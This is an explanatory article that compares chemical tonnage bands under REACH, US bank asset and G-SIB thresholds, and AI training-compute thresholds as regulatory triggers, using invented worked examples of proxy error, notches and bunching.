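# Chemical tonnage, bank assets and AI training compute as regulatory triggers

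## What a quantity trigger does and why regulators use one

A quantity trigger is a rule that imposes duties on a firm when a measured quantity passes a set number, called the threshold or line. Governments use such rules in almost every field they regulate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the request of California's governor, gives some American examples. Businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue are exempt from certain record-keeping rules in labour law, and a chemical plant needs a particular clean-air permit once it could emit 100 tons of a pollutant a year. *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers* (Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju, 2026) notes that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has counted more than 2,500 policies for small and medium-sized firms in its member countries, typically with a size limit.

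Chemicals, banking and artificial intelligence each have a trigger of this kind. REACH, the European Union's chemicals law, requires a company to file more safety data on a substance as the amount it makes or imports in a year reaches 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. US law puts a bank under heightened scrutiny from the Federal Reserve, the central bank, when its total consolidated assets (the combined assets of all the companies in its group) reach $250 billion. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model, one that can handle many kinds of task, poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of computer arithmetic.

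Legislators worry about poisoned workers, bank failures that spread, and AI models that do large-scale damage. Regulators use chemical tonnage, bank assets and training compute as easily measured proxies for these hazards.

### How a line goes wrong

Using size as a proxy for danger can fail in two ways, as an invented example shows. Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 items, which could be substances, banks or AI models. Fifty are dangerous, but finding out which fifty would take months of testing for each item. The regulator knows the size of every item and that dangerous items tend to be large, so it imposes duties on every item above size 100. The duties cover 200 items, including 35 of the dangerous ones. The other 15 dangerous items escape the duties and are missed hazards. The duties on the 165 harmless items are a needless burden.

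Moving the line changes both errors, in opposite directions:

| Line (invented figures) | Items above the line | Dangerous items above | Missed hazards | Needless burdens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size 500 | 60 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Size 100 | 200 | 35 | 15 | 165 |
| Size 10 | 500 | 46 | 4 | 454 |

Lowering the line from 500 to 100 catches 15 more dangerous items and burdens 125 more harmless ones, about eight for each danger caught. Lowering it from 100 to 10 catches 11 more and burdens another 289, about 26 for each. Whether to lower the line depends on how bad a missed hazard is compared with a needless burden, which these counts don't measure and people will disagree about. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside audits of AI companies, calls the two errors "false negatives" and "false positives" and notes that some stakeholders will tolerate more of one and some more of the other.

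Only a better proxy reduces both errors at once. If size were unrelated to danger, about ten of the 200 largest items would be dangerous, the same 5% as in the whole thousand. Instead, 35 are, so selecting by size catches about 25 more dangerous items than selecting 200 at random would.

### Cheap, early and hard to dispute

A regulator could examine all 1,000 items instead of setting a threshold. It uses a quantity because examination is slow and expensive, and because the quantity has practical advantages that the hazard lacks.

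The plainest reason to use a quantity trigger is that a quantity costs little to measure. For AI, training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, can be calculated without examining the model itself. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) shows how. One Nvidia A100, a chip for training AI, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. Multiplying that by the number of chips and the length of the run in weeks gives the training compute. At that rate, 10^25 operations would take about 53,000 of these chips one week.

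Firms also know the number early. A developer estimates training compute beforehand for its own budget, while test results exist only after training and effects on society only after release. This timing limits what a law can require. As *The California Report* points out, a developer can hardly follow rules on handling training data if it learns only after release that the rules applied. California has since made this a consideration in statute. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department must review the state's AI definitions every year and consider whether a firm can tell before training that it falls under them, how complicated that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

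A quantity can still be disputed if outsiders haven't checked it or if people disagree about what to count. Heim and Koessler argue that outsiders, such as the companies that rent out the chips, can check a compute figure without seeing anything secret, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the existing compute rules rely on figures that developers report themselves. Heim and Koessler also noted in 2024 that there was no standard method for counting compute. They wanted to count only the main training run, whereas a recital of the AI Act also includes later fine-tuning.

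A threshold limits disputes over measurement mostly to the firms near it. *Buenas notches* (Slemrod 2013), a survey of such cut-offs in tax law, compares this to grading. If a professor gives scores out of 100, every student has a reason to argue for one more point. With letter grades, only the students near a boundary do, but they argue harder. Similarly, a firm at 1.01 times the threshold has a strong reason to dispute the count, while a firm at ten times the threshold has none.

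All this comes with some loss of accuracy. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) notes that developers can measure training compute reliably but that it may predict risk poorly, whereas figures on how people use a released model may reflect risk well but be hard to collect. Heim and Koessler propose matching the duty to the quality of the proxy, so that a crude proxy triggers only light, provisional duties and a more precise test decides the rest. In the invented example, the 165 needless burdens hardly matter if the duty is to send in a form, but they matter a great deal if it is a year of testing. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise argues that compute should not define the conditions under which a risky activity may go ahead.

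### Standing in for danger, or sparing those who cannot pay

The thresholds discussed so far are meant to pick out the items most likely to be dangerous. Many thresholds have another purpose, which is to spare firms that cannot afford the duties. The two purposes are easy to confuse because both produce a rule that applies above a set number.

The case for sparing small firms rests on fixed costs. A safety report that costs €300,000 takes 30% of the revenue of a firm that sells €1 million a year and 0.3% of the revenue of one that sells €100 million. *Regulation and small business*, a literature survey by Douglas and Land Pejoska for the Australian Treasury, concludes that uniform requirements weigh more heavily on small businesses relative to their size. Economists call lighter rules for smaller firms tiering, and *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering* (Brock and Evans, 1985) models when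 it makes sense. Tiering can also push the burden up to the next size of firm. An American study, described by its researchers in Fortune (2024), reports that firms of around 500 employees spend about 47% more per employee on compliance than small firms do, and 18% more than large ones. The study attributes this partly to exemptions that end as a firm grows.

The size at which a firm can afford the duties may not be the size at which it becomes dangerous. Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, opens with small Chinese businesses that caused a share of water pollution far out of proportion to their size. Kaplow adds that a small firm may be too poor to pay damages, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to restrain it. That is a standard argument for regulating in advance, and it applies most strongly to the firms that exemptions leave out. *The California Report* similarly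 warns against using company-wide measures such as head count in AI regulation, because the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a small organisation can build a hugely influential model, and because a head-count rule would also catch large firms in other industries that are only trying AI out.

Training compute serves both purposes to some degree, since a model that took more operations to train tends to be more capable and to cost more to build. Heim and Koessler list "risk-tracking" and "cost-tracking" as separate features for this reason. California's statute uses a different measure for each purpose. It defines a frontier model by computing power, more than 10^26 operations, and a "large frontier developer" by annual revenue, more than $500 million together with its affiliates. When a law uses a single number, it helps to know which purpose the number serves, because evidence that small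 firms struggle with the duties doesn't show whether those firms are safe.

### The notch

A threshold also changes what firms do, because a firm just below it pays nothing and a firm just above it pays the full cost of the duties. Economists call this sudden jump a notch.

Let F be the yearly cost of the duties and m the profit that the firm earns on each extra unit. If a firm at the line grows by g units, it gains m × g and pays F. It comes out ahead only if m × g is larger than F, which means

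g > F/m.

In another invented example, the line is 1,000 tonnes, the duties cost €300,000 a year and the profit is €1,000 a tonne, so F/m is 300 tonnes. A firm with customers for 1,200 tonnes would earn €200,000 on the extra output but pay €300,000 for the duties, leaving it €100,000 worse off than if it had stopped at the line. A firm with customers for 1,400 tonnes would gain €100,000 by crossing.

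Suppose that without the rule, 60 firms would be spread evenly between 1,000 and 1,600 tonnes, ten to every 100 tonnes. The 30 that would have made between 1,000 and 1,300 tonnes are better off holding their output at 1,000. A plot of the firms by size would then show 30 firms at 1,000 tonnes, none between there and 1,300, and the usual ten per 100 tonnes above that. Economists call an unusual number of firms just below a threshold "bunching" and take it as evidence that firms are avoiding the threshold.

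Per-unit costs widen the gap. If the duties also add k to the cost of every unit, including those below the line L, the firm must grow by more than (F + kL)/(m − k). With k at €100 a tonne, the 300 tonnes become about 444. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, derive a similar formula for income tax in Pakistan, where crossing into a higher bracket raised the tax on a person's whole income. They call the range of earnings just above each cut-off strictly dominated, because anyone in it could have worked less and taken home more. They treat the width of that range as a minimum response, because extra earnings take extra effort and some people who would otherwise earn more than the range also prefer to stop at the cut-off. The gap is likewise a minimum for a firm whose profit per unit shrinks as it expands.

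Kleven and Waseem found heaps of taxpayers just below the cut-offs and fewer above them. But about 90% of wage earners and between 50% and 80% of the self-employed in the dominated ranges stayed there, even though earning less would have left them with more after tax. The researchers suspect inattention and ignorance of the tax rules. A company with a compliance department presumably notices more than a Pakistani wage earner did, but the absence of a heap is still weak evidence that a cut-off is harmless.

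The damage can also extend well above the threshold, because a firm that limits its growth this year starts next year from a smaller base. Jysmä and colleagues studied a Finnish rule that, from 1973 to 2009, charged firms a payroll tax about 2.5 percentage points higher once their yearly depreciation passed €50,500. They estimate that the rule left 18% fewer firms above the threshold than there would otherwise have been, and that the shortfall extended to firms at more than eight times the threshold.

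Kaplow's model of exemptions shows that this need not all be waste. In the model, every unit of output does some harm, and the duties reduce the harm per unit without removing it. The most efficient firms produce above the line and comply, middling firms cluster at the line, and the least efficient stay below it. The firm in the example that is indifferent between 1,300 tonnes with the duties and 1,000 tonnes without makes the same profit either way, so society is better off with whichever choice does less harm. If a tonne does €100 of harm without the duties, staying small does €100,000 of harm. If the duties reduce the harm to €60 a tonne, complying does €78,000 of harm, and society is better off when the firm complies. If they reduce it only to €90 a tonne, complying does €117,000 of harm, and society is better off when the firm stays small.

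Kaplow also concludes that, contrary to the usual argument for exemptions, higher compliance costs do not by themselves justify a higher line. When a higher line leads a marginal firm to shrink and become exempt, the compliance cost it saves equals the profit it gives up, so the two cancel. Meanwhile, firms already clustered at the old line expand, with no duties to limit the harm they do. The model assumes that harm rises with output at the same rate for every exempt firm. It does not account for small items that are as dangerous as large ones, so it can guide a regulator on the notch but not on the 15 missed hazards.

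Slemrod finds that notches do worse than smooth schedules unless lower administrative costs or ease of understanding outweigh their disadvantages. Legislators cannot phase in a safety report gradually, as they can a tax, because a firm either files one or does not. They can, however, break one large jump into several small ones. In the example, three steps of €100,000, spaced well apart, would replace one gap of 300 tonnes with three gaps of 100, although a firm that passed all three would pay as much as before. REACH does this with four tonnage bands.

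## How chemical tonnage bands work

REACH took effect in June 2007. Under its central rule, headed "No data, no market", a company must register a substance with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) before making or importing one tonne or more of it a year in the EU. The company, called the registrant, files a dossier on the substance's properties, uses and safe handling, and pays for any tests the dossier needs. ECHA checks that the dossier is complete but does not approve the substance. Once ECHA issues a registration number, the company may sell the substance throughout the EU.

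*Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), the legal text of the European Union's REACH, explains its use of tonnage in the preamble. Volume gives "an indication of the potential for exposure", so the regulation requires more information at higher volumes. It also requires only companies above a certain volume to assess their substances, so that small firms are spared and the burden falls on companies able to carry it. Tonnage bears only on exposure, but harm also depends on how toxic a substance is, which the registrant has to find out by testing.

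### Counting the tonnes

Take an invented company in Rotterdam that imports a solid additive to stop paint from yellowing. This is its count for one calendar year, following ECHA's *Guidance on registration* (2021):

| Purchase | Tonnes that count |
|---|---|
| 5 tonnes of pure additive from Japan | 5 |
| 40 tonnes of varnish from Switzerland, containing 5% to 10% additive | 4 |
| 3 tonnes of pure additive from a manufacturer in Norway | 0 |
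| 2 tonnes from South Korea for development trials with a few named customers | 0 |
| Total | 9 |

Companies register substances, not mixtures, so the importer of a varnish has to work out how much of each ingredient the varnish contains and add up the amounts of that ingredient across all its mixtures. If the company knows only a range for an ingredient's concentration, it must use the top figure. An exact figure of 5% from the Swiss supplier would cut the amount counted from the varnish from 4 tonnes to 2.

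The Norwegian purchase does not count because Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein also apply REACH. The Norwegian manufacturer registers, and the Rotterdam company is a "downstream user", as is a paint maker that buys all its ingredients inside the EU. The trial batch falls under a five-year exemption for product development, although the company must notify ECHA and pay a fee. The company also subtracts other exempt uses from its total. In one of ECHA's examples, a company makes 120 tonnes of magnesium hydroxide, of which 70 go into medicines, so it registers 50 tonnes and falls into a lower band.

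A manufacturer that exports its whole output still has to register it. Substances inside finished objects count only if the object is meant to release them, in which case the full amount in the object counts, not just the amount released. In an ECHA example, a company imports three products, each containing 60 tonnes of a substance. One isn't meant to release any of it, one releases 40 tonnes and one releases 10, so the company registers 120 tonnes.

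The registrant estimates its volume for the calendar year and must update the dossier if that volume moves into a new band. A company that starts late in the year can use its forecast for the next full year instead.

Each legal entity counts only its own tonnage. If the Rotterdam company imports 2 more tonnes through its own warehouse in Antwerp, its total rises from 9 to 11 and it enters the next band. If a Belgian subsidiary that is a separate legal entity imports those 2 tonnes instead, the parent registers 9, the subsidiary registers 2, and both stay in the lowest band.

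### What each band adds

Annexes VII to X of the law list the required information. The requirements are cumulative, so a registrant at 100 tonnes must meet all those in the first three annexes.

| Tonnes a year per registrant | Annex | Main tests it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to under 10 | VII | Physical properties; skin and eye irritation; skin allergy; mutations in bacteria; poisoning by a single swallowed dose; short-term harm to water fleas and algae; biodegradability |
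| 10 to under 100 | VIII | 28 days of repeated dosing in animals; genetic damage in mammalian cells; a screening study for reproductive harm; short-term harm to fish |
| 100 to under 1,000 | IX | 90 days of repeated dosing; harm to the unborn young of one species; long-term harm to fish and water fleas; build-up in aquatic animals |
| 1,000 or more | X | Harm to the unborn young of a second species; a larger study of reproduction and offspring; in some cases a cancer study; long-term harm to soil and sediment organisms |

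A second column in each annex sets out when a registrant may leave out a test, which can shorten the list a good deal. ECHA's *Steps to gather information for low tonnage substances* (2017) gives the example of an organic solid that a company makes at under 10 tonnes a year. The company already has nine of the 13 physical properties it needs. It may skip boiling point and vapour pressure because the substance melts at 350°C, above the 300°C cut-off for both. It finds the solubility in water in several independent handbooks. The one remaining laboratory test measures how the substance divides between water and an oily solvent, which helps to predict whether it will build up in fat.

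The company knows from experience that the substance burns skin, so it may skip the tests for eye irritation, skin allergy and acute poisoning. It also already has a biodegradability result. To meet the health and environmental requirements, it still needs tests on invertebrates, aquatic plants and bacteria, so the whole registration takes four new tests.

At 10 tonnes, the requirements add the 28-day study, the first test for harm that builds up over repeated doses, such as liver damage. Apart from the test for mutations, the health tests in Annex VII cover harm that appears soon after contact.

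At 10 tonnes, a registrant must also carry out a chemical safety assessment and write it up as a chemical safety report. *Annex A*, a table by the British environment department, Defra, lists what the assessment includes. Every registrant above 10 tonnes classifies the substance's hazards, checks whether it persists in the environment and builds up in living things, and works out the exposure levels below which it expects no harm to workers, the public or wildlife. If the substance is hazardous, the registrant must also estimate actual exposure in each use and compare it with those levels. For example, if the safe level in workplace air is 2 milligrams per cubic metre and spraying produces 5, the ratio is 2.5, and the registrant must recommend ventilation or another measure that brings it below 1. At 9 tonnes, a registrant gives safety instructions and some information on exposure but does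 not have to make this comparison.

From 100 tonnes, registrants need permission for some tests. They can order any missing study in Annexes VII and VIII themselves, but for one in Annexes IX or X they must send ECHA a proposal and wait for its decision, because EU law allows tests on vertebrate animals only as a last resort. A dossier at these volumes may therefore contain a plan and a timetable instead of the 90-day study, and the company can sell the substance in the meantime. Registrants may also propose to fill a gap with computer models or data on a closely related substance, if they can justify it.

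Companies that register the same substance file its test data jointly and share the cost, so the cost of crossing a line depends on how many others have crossed it. If a study costs €120,000 (an invented figure) and four registrants need it, each pays €30,000, while a sole registrant pays the full amount. In the notch formula, F is four times as large for the sole registrant, and so is the range of volumes just above the line that isn't worth producing.

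### Three importers of 9 tonnes and one of 27

If three unrelated companies each import 9 tonnes of the paint additive, each registers in the lowest band, and together they file one set of Annex VII data. None of them has to provide the 28-day study, the reproductive screening or a chemical safety report. A single company that imported 27 tonnes and sold it to the same customers would have to provide all three, although the painters' exposure to the dust would be the same. Fifty companies importing 9 tonnes each would bring in 450 tonnes without any of them reaching the 10-tonne line, while one company importing 450 tonnes would also have to provide most of the Annex IX data.

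The outcome also depends on how the companies arrange their purchases. A manufacturer outside the EU can appoint an "only representative", a person or company in the EU that registers on behalf of the manufacturer's importers. If all three importers buy from one Korean manufacturer with such a representative, the representative registers their combined 27 tonnes and must submit the Annex VIII data. If they buy from three different manufacturers, a single representative acting for all three manufacturers must still file a separate 9-tonne registration for each.

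A larger company can also fill the gap. If a fourth firm registers 500 tonnes of the additive, regulators receive its longer studies regardless of what the three small importers file. The gap is therefore mainly a problem for substances that many companies handle in small amounts and no company handles in large amounts.

Counting tonnage by company makes more sense as a way to spare small firms testing costs than as a measure of exposure. A company that sells 9 tonnes has the same income to spend on tests however many rivals it has. An EU-wide total would track exposure better, but a company could then move into a higher band because a competitor grew, and it could not easily know its rivals' volumes in advance. However, counting by company lets firms stay in lower bands by splitting their imports between subsidiaries.

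National borders also divide the count. Great Britain has run its own version of REACH since leaving the EU's system in 2021. *Guidance for new registrants under UK REACH*, from the British safety regulator HSE, keeps the one-tonne threshold and still counts tonnage per legal entity. A company that once brought 12 tonnes into the whole area and now sends 8 to the EU and 4 to Great Britain drops from the second band to the lowest in both places, with no change in what it sells.

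### Where tonnage does not decide

In the lowest band, the amount of data required also depends on Annex III, a short set of criteria for identifying likely hazards. A registrant must provide all the data in Annex VII if there are signs that the substance could cause cancer, mutations or reproductive harm, or that it persists and builds up in living things. The same applies if the substance probably meets the criteria for any other health or environmental hazard class and has widespread uses, for example in consumer products. Otherwise, the registrant must provide only the physical properties and any health and environmental results it already has.

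In one of ECHA's scenarios, consumers use a hobby glue that contains the substance. Neither databases nor computer predictions point to a hazard, so the company files the reduced set of data. It would have had to file the full set if experience with the substance or its similarity to another had suggested a hazard. ECHA publishes an inventory of substances that show warning signs, and a company may rebut a listing with its own data.

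Annex III thus adds a second proxy, predicted toxicity, at the volumes where exposure alone seemed too weak a reason for testing. Its weakness is that there are few signs of toxicity to find for a substance nobody has studied, although computer models can flag some such substances from their molecular structure. According to *Information requirements for the technical dossier for registration*, an overview by CNRS, the French national research centre, only substances already in use before June 2007 qualify for the reduced data set. A company with a new substance must submit all the information in Annex VII. To encourage companies to provide more data, legislators also waived the registration fee for those that file the full set in the lowest band.

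Polymers, the long-chain molecules that make up plastics, are exempt from registration at any tonnage. ECHA says this is because there are so many of them and because experts generally consider their large molecules a reason for low concern. Monomers, the small molecules that link to form polymers, must still be registered. A company that imports a polymer must register any monomer that makes up at least 2% of the polymer's weight and amounts to at least one tonne a year, unless someone earlier in the supply chain has already registered it. For example, a company that imports 60 tonnes of plastic a year containing 3% of a monomer imports 1.8 tonnes of that monomer and must register it. A company that imports 100 tonnes containing 1.5% imports 1.5 tonnes of the monomer but doesn't have to register it, because its share is below 2%.

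Intermediates are substances that a factory uses up in making other substances. Thousands of tonnes of an intermediate can be used with hardly anyone exposed to it, so volume is an especially poor guide to exposure. REACH does not apply to an intermediate that never leaves the reaction equipment. If the factory takes it out and stores it, the company must register it, but needs to submit only limited information if it keeps the substance under strictly controlled conditions from manufacture to use. ECHA gives the example of a company that makes 2,300 tonnes of a substance, 1,700 of them as a strictly controlled intermediate and 600 for other purposes. The 600 tonnes set the band, so the company must submit the data for 100 to 1,000 tonnes and does not have to meet the Annex X requirements. If it could not confirm the controls, it would have to count all 2,300 tonnes.

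Regulators also have two powers of designation, authorisation and restriction, which let them impose duties by decision whatever the volume of a substance. Under authorisation, the European Commission lists a substance of very high concern, such as a carcinogen. Companies may then use it only with permission, which the Commission grants if they adequately control the risk, or if the benefits to society justify the use and no suitable alternative exists. Under restriction, the Commission bans or limits particular uses for everyone. Current restrictions cover asbestos and certain dyes, among other substances. A workshop that makes 200 kilograms of a restricted dye a year does not have to register it, but the ban still applies.

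The exemptions from registration mostly leave these powers intact. The European Union exempts polymers from registration and evaluation but not from authorisation or restriction. Intermediates are exempt from authorisation too. Regulators still need evidence before they can act, and registration is one of their main sources. For a substance that no company makes or imports above one tonne, they have to get evidence elsewhere, such as from academic research or an accident.

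### The American exemption at 10,000 kilograms

The United States sets no minimum tonnage for reviewing new chemicals. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it makes or imports a chemical that is not on the agency's inventory. Since Congress amended the law in 2016, the company has also had to wait for the EPA to reach a finding on the chemical's risk. A company that plans to make or import no more than 10,000 kilograms a year can instead apply for a low-volume exemption, which the EPA reviews in 30 days and can refuse.

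The American threshold is also 10 tonnes, the point at which REACH adds the 28-day study, but it changes the speed of the review. The Act has no fixed set of tests for new chemicals. A company submits the data it has, and the EPA often estimates the rest from similar substances. A firm with 500 kilograms of a new chemical files nothing with ECHA but has to apply to the EPA. With 12 tonnes, it must give ECHA the results of a series of tests and may sell once the dossier is complete. In the United States, it could apply without new tests but could not start until the EPA had decided.

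## How bank asset thresholds work

A bank is systemically important if its failure would badly damage other banks and the wider economy. Banks lend mostly borrowed money, and many depositors and other creditors can demand their money back at short notice, so a troubled bank can fail within days. The Federal Reserve's *Prudential Standards for Large Bank Holding Companies, Savings and Loan Holding Companies* (2019), the rule behind most of the current US system, describes how the damage spreads. Customers and trading partners lose money or services. A bank that needs cash sells assets in a hurry, which lowers the price of the same assets held by other banks. If its sales push the price of a bond down by 2%, banks holding $1 trillion of that bond lose $20 billion on paper. A large bank is also harder for the authorities to wind up in an orderly way, because it has so many customers and creditors.

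The main proxy for this damage is total consolidated assets, an imperfect guide but one that every bank already reports.

### Counting the assets

A bank's assets are what it owns and what others owe it, such as loans, bonds, cash and buildings. Deposits are debts, so they don't count, but whatever the bank buys with them does. A bank that takes in $1 billion of deposits and buys government bonds with the money adds $1 billion to its assets.

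A safe bond and a risky loan of the same value add the same amount to a bank's total assets. Some commenters on the 2019 rule wanted the thresholds to use risk-weighted assets instead, a measure that counts a typical corporate loan in full and a US government bond at zero. The Federal Reserve refused because risk weights mainly measure the chance that borrowers won't repay, not the difficulty of managing a huge organisation or the disruption its failure would cause.

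REACH counts tonnes separately for each legal entity, but the Federal Reserve adds up the assets of the whole banking group under its top holding company. Moving $30 billion of loans into a new subsidiary therefore doesn't change the group's total. A $5 billion loan from the parent to a subsidiary cancels out in the group's accounts. For a foreign bank, the Federal Reserve generally counts only the US operations. A bank with $2 trillion in assets worldwide and $80 billion in the United States stays under the $100 billion threshold, and the Federal Reserve largely defers to its home regulator.

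A bank enters a higher category on its average over four quarters, but leaving is harder. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Categorization of banking organizations*, it must be below the line in every one of the last four quarters. Here is an invented bank near the $250 billion line:

| Assets in $ billion | First quarter | Second | Third | Fourth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 238 | 246 | 255 | 265 | 251 |
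| Year 2 | 244 | 247 | 251 | 243 | 246 |

At the end of year 1 the average passes $250 billion, and the bank has until the first day of the second quarter after the change to comply. In year 2 the average falls back to $246 billion, but the bank stays in the higher category because its assets were $251 billion in the third quarter. It can leave only after four straight quarters under $250 billion, so in the third quarter of year 3 at the earliest.

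The Federal Reserve chose an average so that a brief surge wouldn't move a bank into a higher category. Some commenters also wanted it to be able to excuse temporary increases case by case. It declined, arguing that banks could then no longer predict their category and would have less reason to manage their risks over the long term. It promised to watch for banks that reduce their figures just before the reporting date.

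### What each line brings

As of December 2026, the main US thresholds are $10 billion, $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion in assets. These may soon change, because Berry (2026) reported in October, in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*, that the Federal Reserve planned to raise the thresholds at which tougher standards start. The European Central Bank directly supervises euro area banks with more than €30 billion in assets, along with some smaller ones that it considers significant.

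The $10 billion threshold mostly exempts small banks from rules that larger banks must follow. The *Regulatory Capital Rule*, which three US bank regulators (the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC) adopted in 2019, lets a bank below the threshold replace risk-weighted capital calculations with a single ratio of capital to assets. Capital is funding that the bank need not repay, mainly shareholders' money, and it absorbs losses. A bank with $5 billion of assets and $500 million of capital has a ratio of 10%. That was above the 2019 rule's 9% minimum, so the bank did not have to weight its loans by risk. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, put banks above $10 billion under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's supervision and capped their debit-card fees. Until 2018, some banks between $10 billion and $50 billion also had to run their own stress tests.

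At $100 billion a bank enters a system of four categories, with Category I the strictest. Three kinds of duty grow heavier from one category to the next:

- In a supervisory stress test, the Federal Reserve estimates how much capital a bank would lose in a severe recession. In a company-run test, the bank makes the estimate itself.
- Liquidity rules require a bank to hold cash, or assets that it can quickly sell, against sudden withdrawals. The liquidity coverage ratio compares these holdings with the money that could leave in 30 days of stress.
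- A resolution plan, or "living will", explains how the authorities could wind the bank up.

| Category | Banks covered | Stress tests | Liquidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | US G-SIBs, the banks with the highest systemic scores | Supervisory and company-run, every year | Full coverage ratio; daily reports |
| II | $700 billion or more in assets, or $100 billion or more with $75 billion of cross-border activity | Supervisory and company-run, every year | Full coverage ratio; daily reports |
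| III | $250 billion or more, or $100 billion or more with $75 billion of nonbank assets, short-term wholesale funding or off-balance-sheet exposure | Supervisory every year; company-run results published every other year | Full or reduced ratio and daily or monthly reports, depending on short-term wholesale funding |
| IV | All others with $100 billion or more | Supervisory every other year; no company-run test | Simpler and less frequent internal liquidity tests |

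Under the resolution-planning rule of 2019, Category I banks file plans every two years and those in Categories II and III every three years. US banks in Category IV don't have to file under that rule. The FDIC, which insures deposits and takes over failed banks, has separate planning rules. In June, Sanneh (2026) reported in *FDIC proposes slim resolution plans, lower insurance fees* that the agency had proposed to cut planning requirements for big banks.

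The category also affects what counts as capital. Suppose a bank has $20 billion of capital before it counts a $3 billion fall in the market value of bonds that it might sell. In Category II it must subtract the loss and report $17 billion (ignoring tax). In Category III it may leave the loss out and report $20 billion. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) summarizes changes that US regulators proposed in March. These would require banks in Categories III and IV to count most such gains and losses too, after a five-year transition.

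Congress set the $100 billion and $250 billion thresholds in law, while the Federal Reserve chose the $700 billion threshold. The Fed's main example in support of its choice was Wachovia, a bank with $780 billion in assets whose losses destabilized the financial system in 2008 before another bank bought it.

### The four $75 billion tests

Of two banks the same size, one might take deposits and make home loans in three states while the other borrows overnight from investment funds and trades in 40 countries. The Federal Reserve therefore added four measures besides asset size, each with a $75 billion threshold. They apply only to banks with at least $100 billion in assets, and crossing any one threshold is enough to move a bank into a stricter category.

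**Cross-border activity** is what a bank is owed by people and firms abroad plus what it owes them. A bank that lends $40 billion abroad and borrows $40 billion there has $80 billion of cross-border activity, which puts it in Category II. Some banks wanted to subtract one amount from the other, which would have left this bank with zero. The Federal Reserve replied that subtracting could greatly understate how international a bank is. It reasons that a bank with business in many countries is harder to run, and harder to wind up because national laws may stop money from crossing borders.

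**Nonbank assets** are those that the group holds in subsidiaries other than banks, such as a stockbroking firm. The type of asset doesn't matter, so a government bond counts if the stockbroker owns it but not if the bank does. Commenters objected that stockbrokers for ordinary savers often hold large amounts of safe government bonds. The Federal Reserve answered that these subsidiaries may face lighter supervision than banks and that sorting the assets by type would be costly, since banks don't report them that way.

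**Short-term wholesale funding** is money a bank borrows, mainly from financial firms and other large lenders, and must repay within a year. These lenders tend to withdraw their money faster than households with insured deposits do. The Federal Reserve gives more weight to kinds of funding it considers less stable, and averages the weighted total over 12 months.

**Off-balance-sheet exposure** covers promises that could later become assets or losses, such as unused credit lines. If a bank has promised companies $80 billion in credit and they all draw on it in full during a crisis, the bank must find that money while the crisis is under way.

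The tests can put a smaller bank under stricter rules than a larger one, as four invented banks show:

| Total assets | Largest other measure | Category |
|---|---|---|
| $95 billion | $80 billion of cross-border activity | None |
| $130 billion | $80 billion of cross-border activity | II |
| $180 billion | $90 billion of nonbank assets | III |
| $240 billion | $30 billion of off-balance-sheet exposure | IV |

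Commenters complained that the Federal Reserve had not justified the $75 billion figure. It replied that $75 billion is 30% of the assets of a $250 billion bank and 75% of those of a $100 billion bank, so any bank in that range that reaches it is heavily concentrated in one kind of risk. It also found that a $75 billion line would catch the banks that account for most of each activity. One commenter suggested a weighted average of the measures, but the Federal Reserve wanted a high level of any single risk to be enough. In an average, low figures on the other measures might offset the $130 billion bank's foreign business.

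### The G-SIB score

For the largest banks, regulators use a score that combines several measures. A bank with a high enough score is a global systemically important bank (G-SIB), which places it in Category I and means it must hold extra capital, called a surcharge. The idea comes from the Basel Committee, an international group of central banks and bank supervisors. The Federal Reserve treats the parts of the score as proxies for the harm a bank's failure would do. It set the surcharges in 2015 on the principle that a bank whose failure would do twice as much harm should be about half as likely to fail.

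Banks in Categories I to III calculate the score every year. According to the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), a proposal to revise the score, the current version has 12 indicators in five groups. Each group carries 20% of the weight. For each indicator, a bank divides its own amount by the total for large banks around the world:

score = 10,000 × the sum of (weight × bank's amount ÷ world total)

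Multiplying by 10,000 turns the shares into points, so a bank with 1% of every total scores 100. The threshold is 130 points, so a G-SIB's average share of the activity of the world's large banks is at least 1.3%.

The table shows how to calculate a hypothetical bank's score, using the world totals for the end of 2024 in the Federal Reserve's *GSIB Framework Denominators*. The indicators within each group have equal weights, so the bank averages its percentage shares and multiplies the result by 20.

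| Group | The bank's amounts | Average share | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | $1.5 trillion of total exposures | 1.30% | 25.9 |
| Interconnectedness | $150 billion of claims on financial firms, $200 billion of debts to them, $300 billion of its own securities in issue | 1.48% | 29.6 |
| Substitutability | $50 trillion of payments, $2 trillion of clients' assets in safekeeping, $300 billion of new shares and bonds underwritten | 1.80% | 36.1 |
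| Complexity | $10 trillion of privately traded derivatives, $60 billion of securities for trading or sale, $8 billion of assets without a market price | 1.22% | 24.4 |
| Cross-border activity | $400 billion of foreign claims, $300 billion of foreign debts | 1.39% | 27.8 |
| Total | | | 143.8 |

The score rounds to 144, so the bank is a G-SIB. The bank's highest-scoring group is substitutability, which reflects how hard it would be for other firms to take over its services if it failed.

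One point is about $58 billion of total exposures, $14 billion of underwriting or $1.2 billion of assets without a market price, because the world totals for these indicators differ so much. A bank can therefore pass 130 points without being especially large. At the end of 2024 State Street, which looks after securities for investment funds, was a G-SIB with about $350 billion in assets, while US Bancorp, a mainly domestic lender, was not one despite having about $680 billion.

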